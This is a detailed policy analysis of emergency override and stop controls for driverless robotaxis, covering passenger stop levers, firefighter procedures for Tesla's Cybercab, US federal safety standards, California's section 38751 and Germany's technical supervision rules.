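In 2019, the industry consortium recommended that a car search for a spot outside the traffic lanes before stopping. At ordinary speeds, pulling Tesla's door lever stops the car immediately instead. Tesla warns that at high speeds, pulling the lever "might initiate a pull over instead of an immediate stop". That seems sensible, but Tesla doesn't say at what speed the behaviour changes, so a rider can't know in advance what the lever will do.

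In both cases the car stops "as soon as safely possible", which presumably means the automated driving system (ADS) decides when it is safe to stop. This protects a rider who pulls the lever on a railway crossing, but it is less reassuring if the rider pulled the lever because the ADS had failed to notice a danger.

News reports of robotaxi incidents more often describe passengers in stopped cars than in moving ones. The riders on the tracks in Phoenix and San Diego and those stranded in Wuhan's traffic all needed to get out. Reporters cover strandings but not uneventful stops made by passengers, so these cases can't show how often passengers need to stop a moving car. They do show that a stop control is of limited use unless the rider can also get out safely.

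### Who may order a stop

In *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a post on his Safe Autonomy blog, Carnegie Mellon professor Koopman asks who should be able to use an emergency override. Human drivers can brake, flee or drive through smoke as long as they accept responsibility for the result, but a robotaxi may have nobody aboard who is fit to do so. Koopman thinks an eight-year-old riding alone should probably not be able to get out in the middle of a highway to avoid school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to stop a car that is about to enter floodwater, or to escape with a younger sibling when a battery fire fills the cabin with smoke. He also asks whether a car should disable its overrides for a drunk adult.

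Here is how four possible rules would work for the drunk adult and the 14-year-old, with some detail added to each case.

| Rule | A drunk adult wants to get out on a freeway | A 14-year-old's car is heading for floodwater on a city street |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sober, licensed adult may override | The car drives on, which is usually safer | The car may drive into the water |
| Anyone may order an immediate stop | The car stops in a fast lane | The car stops short of the water |
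| A remote employee decides | The rider waits, usually without harm | The answer probably comes too late |
| Anyone may order a stop, and the car's speed determines which kind | The car leaves the traffic lanes and stops | The car stops short of the water |

Limiting overrides to sober, licensed adults would exclude many of the people for whom robotaxis are most useful. Drunk passengers can have real emergencies too, and they need to get out of a burning car as urgently as anyone else.

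Remote staff may not have time to decide whether to stop the car. Suppose the 14-year-old's car is travelling at 30 mph and she sees the water 100 metres ahead. Moderate braking takes 30 metres, which leaves about five seconds for someone to order the stop. She might manage that herself, but an employee would have to answer, understand what she was seeing and act in the same time. Koopman adds on Safe Autonomy that remote staff are expensive and that a natural disaster would produce many distress calls at once. He also expects trouble on New Year's Eve, when staff would have to screen requests from passengers who may be drunk.

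Letting the car's speed determine the kind of stop seems the best of these rules, and Tesla's door lever roughly follows it. Tesla avoids the hardest question about children by refusing to carry anyone under 13. The speed rule works least well when floodwater covers a fast road, because the car may try to pull over, and the edge of a road is usually its lowest part, where the water could be deeper. The Cybercab has only 5.7 inches (14 centimetres) of ground clearance, and its battery forms the cabin floor. Leh (2026) reports in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that floodwater was one of the concerns when the city's emergency crews trained on the car in late September, before a spell of severe weather.

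A possible fix is to let a rider force a stop in the lane at any speed by continuing to hold the lever up. A drunk passenger could abuse that on a freeway, but requiring a hold of a few seconds while a recorded voice gives a warning would at least keep a careless pull from stopping the car. The delay would also use up some of the time the rider has.

A stop control doesn't help a passenger who needs the car to move. Koopman describes a rider threatened by attackers at a red light, and another in a burning town whose car won't drive through heavy smoke. A command to leave is riskier than a command to stop because it may mean driving in conditions the automated driving system wasn't built for. It might still be worth offering in the fire if the rider's only alternative is to stay there.

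### Whether passengers should have a steering wheel

A steering wheel would let a capable passenger do all of this, including driving out of the smoke. It would also let a passenger who was drunk, untrained, too young to drive or mistaken take over while the ADS was driving well. Even a licensed driver would be taking over a moving car with no warning and little sense of the traffic around it. Uber's operator in Tempe had training and a wheel in front of her, and still looked up too late. Working robotaxis carry passengers all day and rarely face an emergency in which a passenger could drive better, so free access to a wheel would very likely cause more crashes than it prevented.

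However, this argument doesn't apply to a controlled stop, because the passenger decides only that the trip should end. The ADS still steers, brakes and monitors the road. On a city street, the worst likely result of a mistaken stop is a blocked lane. An immediate stop from freeway speed is more dangerous, so on freeways the control should make the car pull over instead.

The argument also does not rule out a steering wheel for people other than passengers. A company could keep passengers from using the wheel but unlock it for a firefighter, much as Waymo does with manual mode.

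### How a firefighter holds a Cybercab in place

Tesla's June 2026 emergency guide sets out four steps for immobilising a Cybercab.

1. The crew calls Tesla's support line for first responders, or talks through the speakers on the outside of the car, and asks staff to immobilise it.
2. They "cage" the car by placing obstacles in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see them. If nobody at Tesla answers, they do this before touching the car.
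3. They put chocks under the wheels.
4. They open a door and keep it open, which disengages the ADS and puts the car in Park.

Tesla also wants crews to wait for its staff to confirm that the ADS is off before doing much around the car. As with a Waymo, though, nobody needs permission to keep the car from driving away.

Cutting the power is harder. The main cable loop that firefighters cut is under the hood. While the car has power, Tesla's staff normally have to open the hood remotely, and if they can't, the company sends a team. A crew that can't reach Tesla's staff can cut through to a second loop behind the trim on the passenger side of the cabin.

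The most reliable way for a crew to make a Cybercab safe to work on is to shut it down completely by cutting a loop and the cable to the low-voltage battery, then waiting two minutes. This silences the outside speakers, so the crew needs another way to talk to Tesla. The loss of low-voltage power also sets the parking brake, which makes the car much harder to get out of the road.

### How anyone moves it

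After the launch, Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* reported that crews might have to push a stranded car and steer it by turning the front wheels with their hands. Tesla's June guide includes both steps, but in separate procedures. Crews could combine them, but the guide doesn't instruct them to. Tesla allows crews to push the car a very short distance to clear a road if it has low-voltage power and there is little risk of fire or electric shock. Turning the tyres by hand is part of the towing procedure, to help line the car up with the truck.

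Gizmodo also quotes lines about a "Tow Mode" and "onboard vehicle controls" that are not in the June text, so it was probably quoting a later version. The onboard controls matter more than the pushing. On 7 and 8 September, two riders posted videos of a joystick on the Cybercab's touchscreen, with buttons to stop and honk. Neither rider could move the car with it, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. Both videos show chargers, so Tesla staff may use the joystick to park at them.

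Responders can apparently use the onboard controls too. Tesla's plan for them, as quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, allows them to move a car that is in the roadway. They must be in uniform and show a badge to a camera on the door pillar, and a Tesla employee then unlocks the controls. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* confirms that responders move the car through the touchscreen. The Cybercab therefore allows a manual takeover even without a steering wheel.

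| Way to move a stuck Cybercab | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Hand signals to the ADS | A working ADS that can see and understand the signals |
| Remote driving by Tesla | A good connection and healthy vehicle systems |
| The on-screen joystick | Low-voltage power, a working screen and an identity check by Tesla |
| Pushing | Low-voltage power, the car in Neutral, help from Tesla and a speed below 5 mph |
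| Towing | A truck that can carry the car with all four wheels off the ground |

Several of these methods can fail together. If a collision cuts the low-voltage power, the crew can't use the joystick or push the car, and Tesla advises against reconnecting the power after a crash. If the phone network is down, nobody can unlock the joystick. A tow truck doesn't depend on the car's power or the phone network, but it has to get through the traffic.

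An Austin fire captain also worries that gloves, sweaty or dirty hands, or damage to the car could make the touchscreen useless, according to *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026). *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars.

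A wheel is easier to use in gloves than a touchscreen, and every firefighter already knows how to use one. But it might help less than its supporters expect. Tesla has built some test Cybercabs with a wheel and pedals, but the wheel is "steer-by-wire", meaning it sends electrical signals to the steering. It would presumably fail in a car without power, just as the joystick does. Tesla would probably also lock it until someone had checked a badge. A cheaper improvement might be a rugged hand controller that firefighters could plug into the car, like the one on the Las Vegas shuttle, as long as each fire engine carried one. It would work best if every car company used the same plug.

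Zoox told Senator Markey that its remote staff can't steer or brake its robotaxis, so it may have fewer options for moving a stuck vehicle. Fire crews also have to learn Zoox's procedure separately. By February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page had 18 responder plans from 16 companies, including one for the Zoox robotaxi.

### The federal standards that assume a driver

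In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Regulators wrote these standards for human drivers. The table covers the standards that NHTSA has questioned Tesla about, as listed in Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), and the changes NHTSA has announced.

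| Standard | What it covers | Change by NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and warning lights | Planned |
| 102 | Display of the selected gear | Proposed |
| 108 | Lights, including turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back | Planned |
| 111 | Mirrors and the rear-view image | Planned |
| 126 | Stability-control warning lights | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes, which a "foot control" must activate | Proposed |

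Most of these rules require equipment that gives the driver information or makes driving easier, so they have little purpose in a car that nobody drives. The foot brake is different because it also lets a person in an ordinary car override the software and stop the vehicle.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the brake standard's requirement for hand- or foot-operated controls in vehicles "designed never to be operated by a human". The existing rules would still apply to self-driving cars that keep manual controls. Primary Ignition expects no change to take effect before 2028. Abraham points out in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* that the old standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes its revisions.

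### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's self-certification

A company whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards can apply for a temporary exemption. Zoox applied in August 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, lights, mirrors and brakes. It argued that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, with a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. Chemello reports that Holon, which makes driverless shuttles, also has an exemption.

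Instead of applying for an exemption, Tesla certified that the Cybercab already meets every applicable standard, which would free it from the limit of 2,500 vehicles. On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency writes in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car.

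*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA followed up in mid-September with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath, with up to $139 million in penalties at stake. The agency asked, among other things, whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them. Tesla answered but asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains no information. By November, NHTSA had not announced any finding.

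Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told International Business Times that he saw no "reasonable interpretation" under which the Cybercab could comply (*NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*). The brake standard makes no exception for cars without a driver, so Tesla's case would look weak if it argued that a rule about a driver's foot can't apply to them. NHTSA would hardly have needed to exempt Zoox from the standard, or to propose changing it, if it already excluded such cars. Still, regulators sometimes rewrite a rule only to make it clearer, and NHTSA is the first to interpret its own standard.

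### What leaving out the controls saves

Leaving out the wheel and pedals saves money on every car, so the saving matters most to a company that plans to build many. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Elon Musk's strategy depends on producing Cybercabs by the millions. If omitting the controls saved $800 a car, a figure invented for illustration, a fleet of 2,500 would save $2 million and a million cars would save $800 million. If each car drove 200,000 miles, the saving would be less than half a cent a mile, too little for most riders to notice in the fare.

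The saving also depends on what replaces the controls. A STOP button and a joystick on a screen that the car needs anyway add little to each vehicle's cost. Staff to check badges cost more, but Waymo employs people to do similar work for cars that have steering wheels.

### An incentive to leave out the joystick

NHTSA's brake proposal could discourage companies from installing emergency controls. It would drop the requirement for brake controls only in vehicles that no human is ever meant to operate. A Cybercab with a joystick for firefighters arguably doesn't qualify, since a person can drive it, if only slowly and briefly. If NHTSA reads that condition strictly, a company could avoid the brake-control requirement by removing the joystick, and fire crews would lose one of the few ways to move the car.

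NHTSA could prevent this by stating in the final rule that a low-speed control for emergency crews does not count as human operation. The final rule would also be a good place to require a stop control for passengers, because it would remove the brake pedal that has always done that job. The requirement would need to cover both what the control does and how the company labels it. Otherwise, a button marked STOP that only sends the car a request to pull over might satisfy it.

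## California's override and emergency-response rules

Since 1 July 2026, California's emergency rules have required robotaxi companies to answer an official's call within 30 seconds and to give the person who answers some power over the car. The rules don't require the car to have a steering wheel, a joystick or any other control that a police officer could use to drive it. The state developed this arrangement in stages, and the law is still unclear about who must be able to move a car that won't move itself.

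### From the brake pedal to the telephone

California first allowed self-driving cars on its roads in 2012. To go beyond testing, a company had to certify that the car's "operator" could easily disengage the ADS and take control in several ways, such as with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. The lawmakers evidently pictured someone in the driver's seat. But they also allowed for empty cars, whose operator is whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage", and let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set extra conditions for such cars.

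The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and for driverless cars in April 2018. The 2018 rules required the communication link that Cruise's cars had and a plan telling police how to deal with the vehicle. Under these rules, the DMV could not impose any penalty milder than suspending or revoking a permit. Companies with test permits had to report when the ADS disengaged, but companies running a commercial service did not. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned from social media and the news when robotaxis began to stall in San Francisco.

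Complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials led to Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in September 2024 and added section 38751 to the Vehicle Code. The draft of 16 May 2024, in the California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), included requirements that are not in section 38751 as enacted. Each car would have needed a device to show people 100 feet (30 metres) away that it was disabled or following an official's directions. Companies would have had to report every quarter how often their cars stopped because they could no longer drive properly, and to fix any software error that led to a traffic conviction within 60 days.

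The Legislature also changed what a remote operator must be able to do, replacing the draft's "disable" with "immobilize" and "move" with "cause the autonomous vehicle to move". Remote assistants only send instructions to the ADS and never drive, so a company could hardly claim that they move the car, but they can cause it to move. The new wording lets companies such as Zoox keep designs that exclude remote driving.

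The DMV implemented the law through regulations approved on 28 April 2026. Their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

### What section 38751 requires

The law applies to vehicles that drive without a human operator on board. It imposes these main duties, according to the text on the legal website FindLaw:

| Subject | What the company must do | Main limit |
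|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | Run a free line for officials whenever its vehicles are on the road, and answer within 30 seconds | No deadline for solving the problem |
| Voice link | Fit each vehicle with a device that connects a nearby official to a remote operator within 30 seconds | Heavy lorries exempt |
| Remote operator | Give the operator the ability to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, "or" cause it to move as the official directs | Unclear whether one ability is enough |
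| On-board override | Give police and firefighters access in an emergency, and train them | Only vehicles that have an override; heavy lorries exempt |
| Permits | Certify compliance with the duties above before the DMV renews, reinstates or expands a permit | The company certifies itself; heavy lorries exempt |
| Geofencing | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | The deadline covers the direction, not the cars' departure |

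Whoever answers the telephone must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Waymo runs more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), too many for anyone to follow at once. A map showing where each car is and whether it has stopped would presumably meet the requirement.

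The 53-minute call during San Francisco's power cut, most or all of it spent on hold, would now be illegal. However, a company could still legally answer in ten seconds and then take an hour to clear the street. After the Fourth of July gridlock, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require companies to be able to clear a stuck car from a traffic lane immediately, a requirement that would fill this gap.

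Ambulance crews have weaker rights than police officers and firefighters. The law counts all first responders as emergency response officials, so a paramedic can call the hotline and ask the operator to move the car or release it. But the clause on access to the on-board override names only law enforcement and firefighters. Many California paramedics work for fire departments, which narrows the difference, but a private ambulance crew might have to wait for the operator to agree.

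### Vehicles "equipped with an override system"

The on-board override requirement applies only to vehicles "equipped with an override system" that a person at the scene can use to move them. A company that builds a car without one doesn't have to unlock an override or provide training on it. The California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the new requirements. It omits the condition, so a reader could easily think that every vehicle must have an override.

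The condition is hard to reconcile with the 2012 law. Section 38751 defines the override by referring to the older clauses on disengaging the ADS and taking control by brake, accelerator or steering wheel. Those clauses apply to every company that wants a deployment permit. If every deployed car already had to meet them through controls in the cabin, the words "equipped with" would be unnecessary. More likely, the state now accepts that the "operator" of an empty car may be elsewhere and take control by other means.

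A Waymo with a steering wheel clearly falls under the clause. Tesla's Cybercab probably would too if it operated without a driver in California, since an officer can move it with the on-screen joystick once Tesla has unlocked it. Tesla could avoid the duty by removing the joystick, which a strict reading of NHTSA's proposed brake standard might also encourage. Tesla would gain little, because it would still need the telephone line, the voice link and someone able to deal with the car. Even so, the state has given companies a small reason to leave out a control that it wants firefighters to be able to use.

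### Whether one ability is enough

On a literal reading, the "or" in the remote operator's list might mean that one of the listed abilities is enough. A company could then comply even if its staff could immobilise a car but neither get it moving again nor release it to an officer. The power to immobilise a car would have been useless in most of the incidents that troubled San Francisco, because the car had already stopped in the way.

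The clause on on-board overrides uses "or" differently. Officers must have access so that they can "completely immobilize the vehicle or cause the vehicle to move as necessary". They can do what is necessary only if both options are available. If "or" has the same meaning in the remote operator's list, the operator needs all three abilities and chooses whichever suits the emergency.

But that reading goes too far. A remote operator cannot let an officer move a car that has no controls for the officer to use, except perhaps by pushing it. If all three abilities were required, every vehicle would need an on-board override, and the condition in the override clause would have no purpose. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless.

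The most sensible interpretation is that the operator must be able to immobilise the car and have at least one way of getting it moved. The California State Assembly's summary of the law lists immobilisation as a separate item and the two ways of moving the car as alternatives. But that summary is in a background paper written nearly two years after the bill passed, so it is weak evidence of what the Legislature meant, and a company could still argue for the literal reading in court.

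The 2026 regulations make the question less important in practice. According to the same summary, remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to follow first responders' instructions, as well as immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. If the vehicle has an override, they must also be able to help responders use it. The instructions would presumably include moving the car, so a company whose staff could only stop its cars would have trouble complying.

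A remote assistant can move the car only through the ADS. If the ADS has failed, a company that meets every legal requirement may still need a tow truck to clear the road.

### Geofencing

An official can send an emergency geofencing message by any commonly available means, such as a telephone call, and can describe the area with a street address, an intersection or coordinates. The message must state how long the restriction lasts, and the official can extend it.

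The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of being told to. A car in the middle of a zone with a radius of 1,000 feet (300 metres) then needs about 45 seconds to get out at 15 mph, if the road is clear. During the power cut, San Francisco told companies at 5:32 pm to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. Under the new law, Waymo would have had to direct its cars by 5:34. Even then, a car waiting for a remote assistant's answer at a junction where the traffic lights were out might not have been able to leave.

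Agencies also have to prepare before they can send messages. When an agency notifies a company that it wants to start, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to explain how. A city that first gave notice on 1 July 2026 might not have had these instructions until mid-August.

The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action. A fire or a shooting clearly qualifies, but a crowd leaving an annual fireworks display probably doesn't. Unplanned road closures might qualify. Waymo said such closures contributed to the congestion on 4 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. For foreseeable crowds, a city would need the company's agreement or a different legal power.

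### Heavy lorries

Until April 2026, California did not allow driverless vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more when fully loaded. The new regulations let companies apply to run them. Section 38751 still requires the telephone line, a remote operator with the listed abilities, and a way of responding to geofencing messages. It exempts commercial vehicles of this weight, except passenger transport vehicles, from the voice link, the override clause with its training duty, and the certification that other companies need before the DMV renews a permit. The DMV may write separate emergency rules for lorries in consultation with the California Highway Patrol.

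Exempting lorries from the override clause makes some sense, because an officer who can drive a stalled car round a corner may not know how to reverse an articulated lorry. The missing voice link is harder to defend. The link needs little more than a microphone, a speaker and a data connection, and an officer beside a stationary lorry needs to talk to the company as much as one beside a robotaxi does.

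The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains the proposed rules, also notes that police may have to direct a driverless lorry off a freeway during an emergency and onto a detour outside its operating limits. The lorry might then have to go into a minimal risk condition, and could block the detour.

### What changed after comments

The DMV took comments on the rules in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026. To make the emergency provisions clearer, it repeated parts of section 38751 in the regulations so that companies could find their duties in one place. It also redefined "autonomous mode", partly because a first responder approaching a car needs to know whether the ADS is engaged. It decided that companies must identify each remote staff member when they apply for a driverless testing permit, because it considered these staff critical to safe operation.

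The most important change to the emergency provisions was to how long a geofence lasts. In the first version, cars had to stay out of an area until the agency that closed it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went further than the law. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department agreed and tied the restriction to the period the official sets. The original wording was safer if a busy dispatcher forgot to extend a closure, because the area would have stayed closed anyway. The final version protects companies and people who need a ride from closures that someone has forgotten to lift.

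Companies also objected to the definitions of remote staff because they did not match the industry's usual terms, and the DMV adopted SAE's definitions instead. It stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement after they called the reports burdensome. The DMV explained that the reports had offered little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary cases. Lorry companies no longer had to list every route. For the safety case, the document in which a company argues that its vehicles are safe enough, the DMV asked for a description of how the evidence supports the argument rather than all the evidence.

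These changes mostly favoured the industry, but the DMV could not relax the 30-second and two-minute deadlines because the Legislature had set them. San Francisco's transport agency commented on the revised text on 18 December 2025, the last day of that round and two days before the power cut (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV opened the final round in January, so the city could comment again in light of the power cut.

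### What a 30-second answer costs

The direct fees are trivial. According to the Initial Statement of Reasons, a driverless testing permit costs $3,600 and a change to it costs $70. Staffing the telephone line costs much more, and a rough calculation shows that company size makes a large difference.

If official calls arrived at the rate seen during the power cut and each lasted ten minutes, a reserved team of four would miss the 30-second deadline on about one call in 50. A team of six would miss it on fewer than one in 1,000. The law requires companies to "ensure" an answer within 30 seconds and makes no allowance for late answers, so a cautious company would choose six.

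Keeping six seats filled day and night takes about 25 full-time employees. If each employee cost a hypothetical $100,000 a year, the line would cost $2.5 million a year. By September 2025, Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the Assembly, so the line would cost it about 20 cents a trip. A new company with 20,000 trips a year might manage with two seats, but these would require eight or nine employees and cost more than $40 a trip.

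The extra cost is probably lower than these figures, because staff can do other work between calls and a company in several states needs only one team. Small companies could also share a call centre if its staff could see and control each company's vehicles. But they cannot safely rely on the same staff for both official calls and routine requests from the cars during a surge, as the power cut showed.

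### Enforcement since July 2026

The new duties had been in force for three days when Fourth of July crowds brought San Francisco's traffic to a halt. ABC7 San Francisco reported dozens of stranded Waymos, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported around a dozen. At one intersection, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one when they could have driven round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them slowly realised they had to overtake. The jam alone does not show that Waymo broke the law, since a company can answer every call on time and still leave its cars in the road.

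The most prominent enforcement since then has concerned how Waymo's cars drive. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In a traffic break, police drive across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it.

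The DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation on 11 November and announced the order six days later. The agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states, though it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

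The order shows the value of the DMV's new powers. In 2023, it could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, so it had to negotiate a smaller fleet. The 2026 regulations let it restrict fleet size, area, hours or type of road, so it could take Waymo off freeways without closing the whole service. But a faster hotline would hardly have helped in either incident. The officer on Interstate 280 had to act within seconds.

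Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to companies, gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for this power. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority. The Assembly's paper points out that police need not send the DMV a copy, and that the law sets no penalty. The law therefore relies on companies to forward complaints about themselves, and it is considerably weaker than the May 2024 draft, which would have had police issue the company an ordinary citation.

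### What the immobilisation reports will count

The new immobilisation reports could supply some of the missing data about demand. Companies with driverless testing permits file them monthly, and those with deployment permits file quarterly. The DMV set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the first quarterly reports, which cover the first full quarter after the rules took effect. Waymo's report should therefore include any qualifying stops on 4 July. The DMV does not appear to have published any figures by late November.

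The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has fields for the time of each immobilisation, its location to within about ten metres, its length in minutes and how someone moved the car. The company also enters a code if the car blocked emergency vehicles, stood on rail tracks or interfered with an emergency. Together with the mileage reports that companies must also file, these data would let researchers calculate how many immobilisations occur per million miles and how many were serious.

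However, the definition covers only stops in a travel lane that end with someone retrieving or driving the car. The following table applies it to incidents from Texas and California as if they had all happened under the new rules.

| Incident | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A police officer drives a Waymo off Nueces Street in Austin | Yes |
| A tow truck removes a Waymo with a flat battery from a traffic lane | Yes |
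| Several Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe move off after responders contact remote assistance | Probably not |
| A Waymo waits several minutes at a dark traffic light for a remote assistant, then drives on | Probably not |
| A Waymo on the San Diego trolley tracks reverses through the barrier by itself | No, unless a remote driver moved it |

By Waymo's figures, people retrieved at most 63 cars during the San Francisco power cut, so the reports would have left out at least 1,530 of the 1,593 stops. Omitting those stops is reasonable for measuring how often someone must physically recover a car, but it would greatly understate how often cars depend on remote help.

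The template lists a "command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways of moving an immobilised car, but the definition mentions only retrieval and driving, so it is unclear whether companies should report cases resolved by remote command. If one company reports them and another leaves them out, the first will look much worse. The DMV could fix this with a short clarification, preferably one that includes every stop over two minutes that needed outside help and keeps physical recoveries in a separate column.

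The template is also poorly suited to large outages. Its code for incidents involving several vehicles applies only if they are blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other, so a hundred cars stranded at a hundred different junctions would not qualify. Researchers could still identify such an outage from the times and locations of the incidents if the DMV publishes them.

The template also omits the times when an official first called for help and when the company answered. Adding them would let the DMV check compliance with the 30-second duty against cities' dispatch records. Recording failed override attempts would also help, because the probability of failure on demand is almost impossible to estimate without them.

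### Texas

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, requiring companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan. Such a plan can help responders, but it is less dependable than a legal deadline, and Austin cannot set its own deadline. During the response to the March shooting, the officer on Nueces Street reached Waymo about as quickly as California now requires. But Waymo took half an hour to act on the dispatchers' request, according to council member Paige Ellis, while California allows two minutes. The car blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. If dispatchers had sent a geofencing message within the first five minutes and Waymo had met California's deadline, the car would probably have had time to stay away.

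## Override requirements in Germany, the European Union and UN rules

Since 2021, German law has required every driverless vehicle to have an override that lets a designated person outside the vehicle, or anyone riding in it, deactivate the vehicle at any time. California, by contrast, requires that responders be given access to an on-board override only if the car has one.

Laws can require a device, such as a brake pedal; a capability, such as stopping the car from a distance; or an outcome, such as the car always coming to rest somewhere reasonably safe. An inspector can easily check for a device, but the rule may outlast its purpose, as the American rule on foot-operated brakes has in cars that nobody drives. A rule that requires an outcome lets engineers choose the means, but compliance is much harder to prove.

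### Germany's technical supervision

Germany's rules are in the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), last amended in May 2026. The Act lets a vehicle drive itself within an operating area that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle needs a *Technische Aufsicht* ("technical supervision"), which the Act defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres.

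Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a crashed vehicle and can pass it only by crossing a solid line.

1. The car recognises that going on would break a traffic rule and puts itself in a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. She releases it if the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
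4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

In some situations the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre herself. The car must check it, and must refuse and return to a minimal risk condition if the manoeuvre would endanger people. This veto is fairly narrow, so a car that mistook a plastic bag for a small box could presumably still creep past on her instruction. It would stay where it was if it mistook the bag for a crouching child.

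The supervisor is therefore a remote assistant. She never steers or brakes, so she can't move a car whose ADS has failed.

When the supervisor or an occupant deactivates the car, it must stop "an einer möglichst sicheren Stelle" (in as safe a place as possible) and switch on its hazard lights. It must do the same if the radio link breaks, if someone gains unauthorised access to the link, or if a fault impairs its driving.

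"Deactivation" is a slightly misleading term, because the ADS has to keep driving until it finds somewhere to stop. That suits a passenger who feels ill, but it offers little protection when the ADS has misread the scene. The Cruise car in San Francisco was already trying to find a safe place to stop when it dragged the pedestrian it had hit. If a supervisor had deactivated it just after the collision, the command would have been to do the same thing.

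The Act sets no age or sobriety requirement for occupants, so even the eight-year-old in Koopman's example could order a stop, although the car would choose where. It also does not specify whether the control should be a button, a lever or an icon on a screen. Tesla's STOP button, which only requests that the car pull over, would probably satisfy the Act.

The supervisor may deactivate the car at any time, but she is required to do so only when the car signals that it is necessary. She must then act "unverzüglich", meaning without undue delay. The Act sets no limit in seconds, unlike California's 30-second rule for answering officials. Once the car has stopped, she must contact the occupants and take steps to protect traffic. The Act's list of required vehicle functions does not include a control for police officers or firefighters.

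### The drafters' reasons

The government's main reason for requiring deactivation was the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the draft it sent to parliament. In an ordinary car, the driver can stop the vehicle if necessary. In September 2018, a United Nations road-safety forum resolved that driverless vehicles were compatible with the convention if a person could deactivate them, either from inside or from any distance outside.

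The requirement therefore rested on treaty compliance, and the drafters did not estimate how often anyone would need the override. Rare use is a weak objection to a rule adopted for that reason. But treaty compliance is not evidence that the override prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

The drafters required the supervisor to be a natural person because they feared that an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties. They allowed one person to supervise several vehicles if she could still perform her duties for each. They set no maximum, which could be a weakness in an outage like the San Francisco power cut.

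The supervisor doesn't have to watch the cars continuously. This avoids the problem in Tempe, where Uber asked an employee to keep watching a machine that nearly always worked. But the supervisor's help usually depends on the car detecting that something is wrong.

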